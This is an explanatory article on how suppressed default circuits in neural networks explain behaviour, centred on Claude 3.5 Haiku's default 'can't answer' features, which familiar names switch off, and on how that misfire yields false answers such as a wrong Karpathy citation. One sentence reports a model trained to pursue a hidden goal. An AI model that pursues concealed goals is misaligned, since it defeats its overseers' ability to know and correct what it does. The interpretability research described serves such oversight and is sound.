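# Suppressed default circuits in neural networks: explaining behaviour by what is switched off

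## How a switched-off component can explain what a model says

A suppressed default circuit is a part of a neural network that is active across a whole class of inputs unless another part silences it. Such circuits can help explain a language model's replies, because a reply sometimes depends on the silencing. The best-known example is a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that familiar names switch these features off, so a list of everything that was active while the model answered would omit them.

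Research on suppressed default circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe a network's internal computation in terms people can follow. Most researchers in the field study what excites a component. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), who study vision models, noted that inhibition has had far less attention, although networks need it to tell similar things apart.

### From tokens to a reply

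A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and produces text one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that a name early in a question can affect the position where the reply begins. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

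Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If $x$ is the vector at some position, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Each part adds to the vector without overwriting it. The running total, which researchers call the residual stream, is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers contributed. Suppression needs no other mechanism, because one layer can add a vector that cancels what another layer added, or that lowers a later unit's total input below the level at which the unit responds.

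### Features and transcoders

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues suspect this is because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead of studying individual neurons. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular city or text about sport.

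They also want the features to be sparse, meaning that only a few out of a very large set are active at any moment. The largest set trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A patient person can look through a few hundred active features, but not all 30 million. However, sparsity also means that nearly every feature is zero on nearly every token, and the zero doesn't show what caused it.

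The tool that produces these features is the transcoder, a trained substitute for a model's MLP layers that expresses their computation through sparsely active features. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues define, the MLP's input $x$ goes through two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the activations of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training penalises the gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. It also penalises the total size of the activations, which keeps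 most entries of $z$ at zero.

For suppression, the important quantity is the pre-activation, which is the input to ReLU, because features with pre-activations of −0.1 and −40 both have an activation of exactly 0.

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active, so a label such as "known answer" is their interpretation of those examples. To check how often this works, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M, a small open research model. They mixed in 50 features from an older kind of tool so that they could not tell which tool each feature came from. They saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. This is encouraging, though the sample was small and the researchers were judging their own method.

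Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the remaining error back in as a fixed correction, which makes the outputs match exactly. However, the corrections have no interpretation, and the two versions may still compute the same outputs differently.

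### Graphs with positive and negative edges

Features become an explanation once it is clear how they affect each other. An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt and one output token, of the active features and their positive or negative influence on one another and on the output. In *Circuit Tracing* the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

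where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Activations are never negative, so the sign of the edge comes from the connection: a positive edge pushes the target up and a negative edge pushes it down. Add up all the edges that arrive at a feature and the result is its pre-activation.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Features for Michael Jordan promote features for basketball, which have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football". The suppression is easy to see because the basketball features are active and the graph routinely includes the output tokens. But the graph normally omits a feature that has been pushed to zero.

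The graphs simplify in other ways too. Ameisen and colleagues prune them heavily, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on the prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Later work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, extends the graphs to cover attention. *Circuit Tracing* treats its graphs as hypotheses that still need testing in the original model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise recommends using large attribution scores to choose which connections to test by experiment.

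### Steering and ablation

The two main kinds of experiment are steering and ablation. Steering sets a feature or direction to a chosen value during a run, while ablation removes a component's contribution by zeroing or replacing it. In both, the researcher observes what changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, ablates features by setting their activations to zero. The mechanics are the same for both. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes changing the list of activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adding the difference, $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, to the MLP's output while the model runs.

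Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and its attribution graph contains one pathway for the final digit and another for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues steered the features for the "6" in 36 to the negative of their normal value, the model confidently gave 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the final digit changed, as expected if the two pathways are separate. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits. If the 8 came from adding the remaining 9 to itself, the matching intervention on the "9" should have given 92 (from 6+6), but it gave 91.

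Two complications affect how much such a test proves. Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the output, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, or raise an absent feature well above its usual range. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are needed because their features capture only part of the mechanism. The way the intervention works also nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next feature will match the graph, so the informative results are the effects further downstream, above all on the model's output.

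Researchers also can't learn about a silent feature by ablating it, because its activation is already zero and zeroing it leaves $z'$ equal to $z$. They have to turn the feature up instead, or turn down whatever is holding it at zero.

### Why a component reads zero

An inactive feature is one whose activation is zero on the prompt under study. A feature can be inactive because something suppressed it, meaning that negative input outweighed its positive input, or because nothing excited it. For example, a feature for Polish surnames is zero on a cake recipe without any other feature suppressing it. The pre-activation helps distinguish these cases. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) points out that it remains informative after the activation has reached zero. But a strongly negative pre-activation is not enough to establish suppression. One also has to check from the separate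 contributions whether the feature would have been active without the negative ones.

A switched-off component is irrelevant to a given reply if switching it on would not have changed that reply. This is separate from whether the component was suppressed, because even a thoroughly suppressed component can be irrelevant.

Mazur and colleagues studied a suppressing feature in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. In their attribution graphs, the feature is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges, including some to features for cats. They proposed that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they used dog prompts for 12 scenes and generated three images per scene for each condition. People then labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Reversing the suppressor's effect alone produced no cats in 36 images. Steering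 the dog features strongly downward removed the dog from 29 images but produced a cat in only one. When the researchers combined the two interventions at lower strengths, a cat appeared in 36.1% of the images.

Lifting the suppression had no visible effect while the dog features were intact, but the combined result suggests that the suppressor does contribute. Mazur and colleagues caution that the combined condition also changed how strongly the dog features were steered, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the suppressor.

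### A default and its release

Nothing in particular about a prompt on dogs would activate the cat features in that example. A default pathway, by contrast, is a mechanism that is active in a whole class of contexts unless something suppresses it, so its positive input is present from the start. Lindsey and colleagues report several such circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ordinary features of the context turn these circuits on, and more specific evidence overrides them.

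Silencing the default releases any component or behaviour that it was suppressing. This is called disinhibition, a term from neuroscience. The net effect is positive because two negative influences act in a row.

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a chat model has a single "can't answer" feature with the activation

$$\max(0,\; 2 + 1 - k).$$

The 2 comes from the dialogue format, which is present whenever a user talks to the assistant. The 1 comes from the presence of a name, and $k$ measures how strongly the model recognises the person or thing named. Suppose also that the model declines to answer whenever the feature is above zero, and otherwise gives the answer its other features promote. Here, "abstention" means declining for lack of knowledge, as distinct from refusing a harmful request.

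| Invented input | Format | Name | $k$ | Sum | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unknown person | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Declines |
| Question about a famous person | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 | Answers |
| Cake recipe, no dialogue, no name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Continues the recipe |

The feature's activation is zero in both of the last two rows. In the recipe row, nothing excited the feature. In the row about a famous person, it had a positive input of 3, the same as for the unknown person, but recognition outweighed that input. The reply in that row depends on $k$, even though $k$ acts only on this inactive feature. If $k$ is reduced from 5 to 0 while the question, format and name stay the same, the activation returns to 3 and the model declines.

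Reducing $k$ from 5 to 4 moves the sum from −2 to −1, so the activation stays at zero. The feature turns back on only when $k$ drops below 3, which is one reason methods that measure the effect of small changes can miss it.

The same zero becomes irrelevant if the question about the famous person is also a request for something dangerous, and a separate mechanism makes the model refuse. Recognition still suppresses the "can't answer" feature, and the sum is still −2, but the model now refuses whatever the value of $k$.

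The formula also allows errors, because $k$ measures how strongly the model recognises the name, not whether it has the fact the user asked for. If the model recognises the name strongly but has no record of the fact, the sum is still −2. The default switches off, and the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce. This is a misfire, in which a default pathway is suppressed when the default would have been right.

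In the invented model, the formula shows the mechanism. A real model has no such formula and has tens of millions of inactive features, so researchers who claim that it answered because something went silent have to address two questions. The first is how they found the silent component. Researchers often use a contrastive pair, which is two closely matched prompts, one that activates the component and one that leaves it silent. The questions about the unknown person and the famous person are such a pair.

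Comparing the two prompts does not show whether the answer depended on the "can't answer" feature being off, because a feature may differ between two prompts without affecting either reply. In the invented model, two interventions on the question about the famous person would give better evidence. Setting the "can't answer" feature to 3 by hand makes the model decline, which shows that the feature can stop an answer. Steering recognition down to zero also makes the model decline, and only this intervention shows that recognition was keeping the feature off.

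## Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers when a name is familiar

The invented "can't answer" feature is a simplified version of a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first gave the model two prompts containing an unfamiliar name. It completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When a user's question was "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", the model ignored the one-word limit and apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name and could not confidently say which sport he played, if any.

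"Pickleball" is a reply we would expect from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport, so a random sport is a better prediction than "I don't know". Researchers call such made-up information hallucination. In a later stage, called finetuning, developers train the model to reply as an "Assistant" character and discourage it from guessing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated guessing as the natural behaviour and looked for a circuit that prevents it.

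Both replies come from the same finetuned network. The paper describes Haiku as operating "as a base model" when it guessed pickleball, but this means only that the researchers left out the markers that divide a dialogue into human and Assistant turns. The apology must therefore depend on something in the input, and the dialogue format is the obvious candidate. But the prompts also differ in wording, since one is a sentence to complete and the other is a question. The replies alone can't separate these explanations, and the attribution graph gives better evidence.

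### How the apology wins

The researchers built the graph for the first token of the apology, "I". Anthropic trained Claude to open its refusals with "I apologize", so a reply that starts with "I" will probably decline, while one that starts with the name of a sport is an answer. The graph therefore shows what made "I" more probable than the name of any sport.

Two pathways run in parallel. In one, features related to sport activate features that promote the names of sports. On its own, this pathway would presumably lead to another guess like pickleball. In the other, the "can't answer" features promote the apology. These features are active in passages where the Assistant questions the premise of a user's question or says it has too little information.

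The "can't answer" features get part of their input directly from features that are active on almost any dialogue between a human and the Assistant. This connection doesn't depend on Batkin or sport, and would also be there if the user had asked for the capital of France. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the "can't answer" features are on by default in any such dialogue. Anthropic's summary of the research calls this result counter-intuitive, and it is an odd default for a model that answers most of what people ask it.

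The "can't answer" features also receive input from a group of "unknown name" features, which are excited by the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a feature for first names in general. A first-name feature doesn't indicate whether a person is famous, and it should respond to "Michael" just as well when the next word is "Jordan". The researchers infer that the "unknown name" features are a second default, active whenever a prompt contains a name. On this account, Haiku can decline to answer just because it fails to recognise Batkin, without detecting that he is obscure.

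One pathway raises the logit for "I", and the other raises the logits for the names of sports. On the Batkin prompt the push towards "I" is larger, so the model apologises instead of guessing a sport. In the paper's account, nothing switches the sports pathway off, so if the "can't answer" features were inactive, the model should name a sport without any other change.

### What changes for Michael Jordan

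Haiku does answer questions, so something must override the default. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesised that features for familiar people and topics do this, and tested the idea by asking the same question about Michael Jordan. The model answered "Basketball". Only the surname had changed, so the dialogue format and the first name should have activated the default as before.

An ordinary graph for the word "Basketball" would have left out any "can't answer" feature whose activation had fallen to zero. However, Ameisen and colleagues explain that a researcher can add an inactive feature to a graph if there is already reason to suspect that it matters. The researchers had found "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt, which gave them reason to trace what influenced those features on the Jordan prompt. Such a graph shows the negative edges into a feature even when its activation is zero.

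Every "can't answer" feature was either inactive on the Jordan prompt or less active than on the Batkin prompt. The negative input came from "known entity" features, which represent familiar people and things, and "known answer" features, which respond to questions the model can answer. Features for Michael Jordan excite both groups. Recognition also suppresses the "unknown name" features, which otherwise help activate the "can't answer" features.

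A small extension of the earlier invented formula captures this wiring, with each group of features treated as a single unit. Let $f$ be the input from the dialogue format, $n$ the input from the presence of a name, and $k$ the activity of the recognition features. Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be positive numbers for the strengths of the connections. The activations of the "unknown name" features, $u$, and the "can't answer" features, $c$, are then

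$$u = \max(0,\; n - \alpha k), \qquad c = \max(0,\; f + \beta u - \gamma k).$$

For Batkin, $k$ is close to zero, so $u$ is about $n$ and $c$ is about $f + \beta n$. For Jordan, $k$ is large, and if it brings $u$ to zero, then $c = \max(0, f - \gamma k)$, which is small or zero.

The model can answer even when the default isn't fully suppressed. On the Jordan prompt, some of the "can't answer" features stayed weakly active, but the model still answered "Basketball". A pathway that depends on the Michael Jordan features supported that answer, as did a general "say a sport" pathway that the word "sport" triggers. The features in these pathways explain why the model gave that answer, and the weakened default helps explain why it answered at all.

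### Steering recognition up and down

If the account is right, raising the recognition features on the Batkin prompt should suppress the default and lead the model to name a sport. Lindsey and colleagues tried this, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. They had chosen their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it less likely that they fitted the labels to the results.

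The change in the reply is the important part of this result, because the procedure almost guarantees that the "can't answer" features become less active. The researchers had identified the recognition features on the Jordan prompt, so if these features carried much information about Jordan himself, steering with them would probably favour basketball. The random answer, chess, suggests that they mainly signal that an answer is available, without supplying one.

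The evidence in the other direction is weaker. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies fit the hypothesis, but they differ from the apology Haiku gave for Batkin, which broke the instruction to answer in one word.

Another difficulty is that the researchers usually inhibit a feature by making it negative. In the earlier invented example, lowering $k$ to −5 would raise the sum to 8, far above the 3 for an unknown person. A negative setting therefore removes the suppression and also excites the "can't answer" features. No real prompt can do this, since activations are never negative. A change in the reply shows that the connection can affect the answer, but not that removing the suppression alone would have changed it.

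### The results that did not fit

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Most results supported the proposed circuit, but some were unexpected. For example, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline.

This result may be less damaging than it looks. In the formula above, forcing the "unknown name" features up to some value $U$ while leaving recognition alone gives

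$$c = \max(0,\; f + \beta U - \gamma k).$$

The "can't answer" features stay at zero unless $\beta U$ is larger than $\gamma k - f$. The recognition features were still active on the Jordan prompt, so they may have outweighed the added input. In that case, the "unknown name" features contribute to the default but can't switch it on alone, which is compatible with the circuit.

Alternatively, the "can't answer" features may have come back on but been outweighed by the basketball pathway, which has much more support on the Jordan prompt than any one sport has on the Batkin prompt. The more serious possibility is that the "unknown name" features have less influence in the real model than the graph indicates. Measuring the "can't answer" features during the intervention would help tell these explanations apart. If they rose and the model still said "Basketball", the basketball pathway outweighed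 the apology. If they stayed at zero, the next step would be to raise the "unknown name" features while partly lowering recognition, as Mazur and colleagues did when they combined two interventions to get cats into pictures of dogs.

The other anomaly is that, in all the interventions, the researchers had to steer the features to values that were high relative to their activations on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. If a few "can't answer" features produced the whole default, restoring them to roughly their Batkin level should have had a large effect on the Jordan reply, even with the stronger competition from basketball. The need for values well above natural levels suggests that other components also contribute.

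A feature can also need a high strength because it fits the prompt poorly. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues took the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replaced the features for Texas with features for California. The model answered "Sacramento". The replacements that needed a higher strength were features that did not represent a US state. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism already active on the prompt. Forcing "unknown name" features onto a question about a world-famous athlete may create a similar mismatch.

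### What the circuit may be missing

The researchers assembled the group of "can't answer" features by hand, and it may be incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". Each "say 'during'" feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew larger. If the default is similarly spread over many narrow features, the ones that the researchers steered would carry only part of it, and the researchers would have to steer them more strongly to make up for the rest.

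The labels may also hide differences within a group. Ameisen and colleagues say they made numerous labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could later chart a feature's activity over every two-digit sum. They think labels such as "unknown entity" probably lump together features with specialised roles at different depths in the network. The "unknown name" group could therefore contain features that contribute very differently to the apology.

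Part of the signal that Jordan is familiar may lie outside the features, in the uninterpreted error corrections. Steering the known features would not change that part.

The analysis probably also misses some effects of attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in both their graphs and their interventions, so neither would capture any change in attention caused by recognising a name. Lindsey and colleagues describe a related case in the same model, from their study of how Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French. A crucial interaction between the features for "antonym" and "large" seemed to work by changing attention. Their method could not detect this interaction, and they call the case a kind of counterexample to their approach.

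The high strengths may have a less worrying explanation. The researchers apply an intervention only up to a chosen layer, which leaves out part of a cross-layer feature's usual effect, and a higher strength may compensate for this. But the procedure also gives researchers some room to find a favourable result. Ameisen and colleagues typically steer several features at once, try a range of layers and use the layer with the largest effect. They call the resulting validation "very coarse".

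They also measured how well their replacement for a model predicts the real model's response to a disturbance. They made the same change in the 18-layer research model and its replacement, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. This result is a reason to trust a short step, such as recognition suppressing the "can't answer" features, more than the whole chain from a name to a reply, although similar figures for Haiku's "can't answer" circuit would be more useful.

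The interventions support the claim that recognition can move Haiku from declining to answering, and to some extent back again. They do not show how much the features the researchers identified contribute to the difference between the Batkin and Jordan replies without intervention.

### Beyond two prompts

Two graphs, each for a single prompt, are weak evidence for a default that is supposed to operate in every dialogue. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they found a very similar circuit when they asked Haiku about a little-known researcher. The direct connection from the dialogue-format features to the "can't answer" features also makes a broader default plausible, because the format features are active on so many prompts.

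The same model also uses disinhibition in at least one other place, its choice of language. English appears to be Haiku's default output language, and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for English quotations suppress other features that would otherwise suppress the English word "large".

The "can't answer" default most likely comes from finetuning, because that is when the model learns to behave as the Assistant. A different case in the same paper supports this indirectly. In a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, features related to the goal were active in every human–Assistant dialogue and received direct input from the dialogue-format features. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning most likely created that link. The pickleball reply can't show whether finetuning created Haiku's default, since it came from the finetuned model. Looking for the same connections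 in a copy of Haiku from before finetuning would be a better test.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the complete "can't answer" circuit in a later Claude model or an open one. Researchers at several organisations have rebuilt the attribution-graph method for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In a joint account from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that this work reproduced many of the original findings. Their examples include the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Gemma-2-2B and a study of how GPT-2 chooses a year later than 1711, but they do not include the default to decline. They note that the behaviours found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. A lack of tools is probably not the main obstacle, because people had by then generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia.

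Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown entities in Google's open Gemma models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) covers the related problem of why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares declining for lack of knowledge with refusing on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts in open-weight models. It describes a shared commitment to refuse, with features specific to each type emerging sharply only in the final layers. If Haiku works the same way, part of its apparent "can't answer" pathway may also be involved in refusing harmful requests. But the comparison addresses how the two kinds of refusal are represented, not whether a familiar name suppresses a default.

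The Batkin and Jordan prompts also can't separate recognising a person from knowing the requested fact, because Haiku recognises Jordan and knows his sport, but neither recognises Batkin nor knows the answer. The "known answer" features could therefore reflect actual knowledge of the answer, or a guess that the model will have an answer because the name is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness of what the model knows. Distinguishing recognition from knowledge requires a question about a familiar person that the model can't answer correctly.

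## A false citation traced to a familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep-learning researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy isn't one of its authors. They then asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote their study. Haiku apologised that it could not confidently name a specific paper by him without checking, and added that he might be a researcher or author.

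The two requests differ only in the name, so they match more closely than the sentence and the question about Michael Batkin did. Haiku gave the better reply about the man who presumably appears less often in its training text. If false answers came only from a lack of information, the opposite would be more likely.

### Weak recognition can be enough

On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active for much the same reasons as on the Batkin prompt. None of the "known answer" features identified on the Michael Jordan prompt were active.

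Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, and gave negative input to the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. The researchers had found these features with a question about basketball, so their activity on a request for an academic paper suggests they aren't specific to sport. They were less active than on the Jordan prompt, but weak recognition may be enough to switch off the default. In the first invented example, the sum was $3 - k$, with $k = 5$ for the famous person. If $k$ were 3.5 for Karpathy, the sum would be −0.5, and the "can't answer" feature would still be at zero.

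The researchers tested the connection in both directions. Raising the "known answer" features on the Batson prompt inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made Haiku hallucinate. The effect grew as they raised the features further. Inhibiting the recognition features on the Karpathy prompt made the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features more active, and eventually Haiku declined to answer. The Karpathy result is more useful for explaining hallucination because the intervention removed an error that the model had made on its own.

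However, the inhibition had to be substantial, which is surprising because the features were only weakly active. With a $k$ of 3.5, a cut of about 15% would bring the default back. The possible reasons for the high inhibition strengths on the Jordan prompt may apply here too. The group of recognition features is also more likely to be incomplete here, because it came from a question about an athlete and may lack features that respond to well-known researchers.

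If the researchers set the features to negative values, as they usually do, the refusal also doesn't show that the features' natural activity caused the false answer. Setting them to zero would be a cleaner test.

### Recognising a person and knowing the fact

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the recognition features were active because Karpathy's name was familiar to Haiku, even though the model had not learned the answer. If so, the mechanism misfired by treating a familiar name as a sign that the model could supply the requested fact. The two usually go together, because a model that has seen a name often has also had more chances to learn facts about the person. But a model could train on a lot of text about Karpathy's career without forming a reliable link between him and any particular paper title.

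In recent models, recognising a name still doesn't guarantee accurate knowledge of the person. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know 93% to 99% of a sample of public figures, but the country of residence they gave for those people matched the public database Wikidata only 87% to 88% of the time. The models also took slightly altered names for the real person in 66% to 95% of cases. Some of this is sensible correction of likely typing errors, but it means that recognition doesn't require an exact match.

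The gap can be much wider in small models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could tell the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the largest model gave fully correct answers in all five attempts for only 19 of the famous athletes, and the smallest for none. The grading was strict and penalised some answers cut short by the length limit, but a more lenient standard still raised the counts to only 33 for the largest model and 6 for the smallest.

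Models may represent the second judgement too. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) describes directions in a model's internal activity that separate facts it is about to recall correctly from facts it is about to get wrong. If Haiku has similar directions, their influence was too weak to keep the default circuit on for the Karpathy prompt.

Haiku may also have done more than recognise Karpathy and learned to associate him with the ImageNet paper. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that wrongly names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the city so often appears near his name. If "known answer" features respond to such associations, they were working normally on the Karpathy prompt, and the error came from what the model had learned about him.

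Inhibiting the features should restore the default under either explanation, so the interventions can't show which is right. Asking Haiku for several facts about Karpathy would help. The features' activity should stay about the same across questions if they respond to his name, but vary with the fact requested if they respond to an available answer.

### Why the false answer was plausible

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model already committed to answering would be expected to produce its most plausible guess. Karpathy works on deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is one of the best known in that field. When the researchers forced Haiku to name a sport for Batkin, it had no comparable information to use and produced answers such as chess.

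*GhostCite* (2026) reports that when models generated citations over repeated runs, the ones that recurred most were well-known papers, such as "U-Net" in computer vision.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this tendency in about 26,000 questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover a person or place. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. For birthplaces, the median popularity was 186 for the wrong answers and 75 for the correct ones. For films, the medians were 5 for the wrong answers and 21 for the correct ones, so wrong answers aren't always the more famous names.

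Fame alone is also a poor explanation because models sometimes make fewer errors when the wrong candidate is the more famous one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this result for questions about scientists, where the error rate for one Claude setting fell from 34% to 17%. It proposes that models follow specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an institution or field. This fits the ImageNet answer well, since the ImageNet paper is famous in Karpathy's own field.

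Models' confidence in wrong answers also points to association rather than simple recognition. In questions about films and songs, Ni and colleagues found that six models were more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. Confidence had a correlation of about 0.1 at most with the subject's popularity. The pattern disappeared for basketball players, whose names rarely appear in the same articles as their birthplaces. This is only indirect evidence about Haiku's default, because confidence in an answer is different from the decision to give one.

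### What familiarity predicts across many questions

A single pair of prompts can't show how many hallucinations are misfires. It may seem that we could find out by checking whether models make more errors about familiar people, but familiarity should have two opposite effects. Let $F$ be the model's familiarity with the subject of a question. If we ignore lucky guesses and errors about facts the model knows, then

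$$P(\text{false answer} \mid F) = P(\text{fact unknown} \mid F) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{fact unknown}, F).$$

The first factor should fall as familiarity rises, because models know more about familiar subjects. The misfire explanation predicts that the second factor will rise. The overall error rate could therefore fall with familiarity even if misfires are common.

The largest test of citation errors measures only the first factor. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. They used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data. For each paper, they combined the true and generated author lists and defined the error rate as the share of names that appeared on only one list. The error rate exceeded 98% for papers with at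 most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to abstain, so the second factor was fixed at or near 1.

Zhong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to pick each paper's author list from four options. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact that it can pick out from a list. If the same is true of Haiku, it may have learned the titles of some of Karpathy's papers without being able to retrieve them, and the "known answer" features may have been partly accurate.

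The relation between familiarity and error also varies with the model and the task. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), which covers 600 entities, DeepSeek V3.2's share of correct statements rose from 37% for the least popular group to 48% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 43% and 46%. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which tests models on assigning medical codes, reports at best a very weak correlation between how common a concept is and how often models invent a code for it.

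### Whether familiarity makes models answer anyway

A model's tendency to abstain can affect how often it hallucinates as much as its knowledge does. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of entities. But Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. This comparison doesn't show whether familiarity influenced which questions each model declined.

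Cheang and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of a familiar subject. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 sentences to complete with a fact, then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as driven by the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They measured the subjects' popularity by Wikipedia page views.

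| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Wrong, driven by the subject | Wrong, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popular subjects produced fewer errors overall, but about 29% of those errors depended on the subject, compared with 1% for the least popular subjects. The share across all the sentences was 16%. These figures suggest that familiarity contributes to a sizeable minority of false answers, although the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. They don't measure how many errors were misfires, because the experiment didn't test whether the model had a default to decline or whether anything suppressed it.

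A second experiment by Cheang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to refuse. They trained it to refuse when it would otherwise make one kind of error, while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the time on errors not driven by the subject, but only 33% of the time on those that were. They attribute the difference to subject-driven errors looking very similar to correct recall inside the model. The result supports the prediction about the second factor, since the model refused less often when a false answer came from a strong association with the subject.

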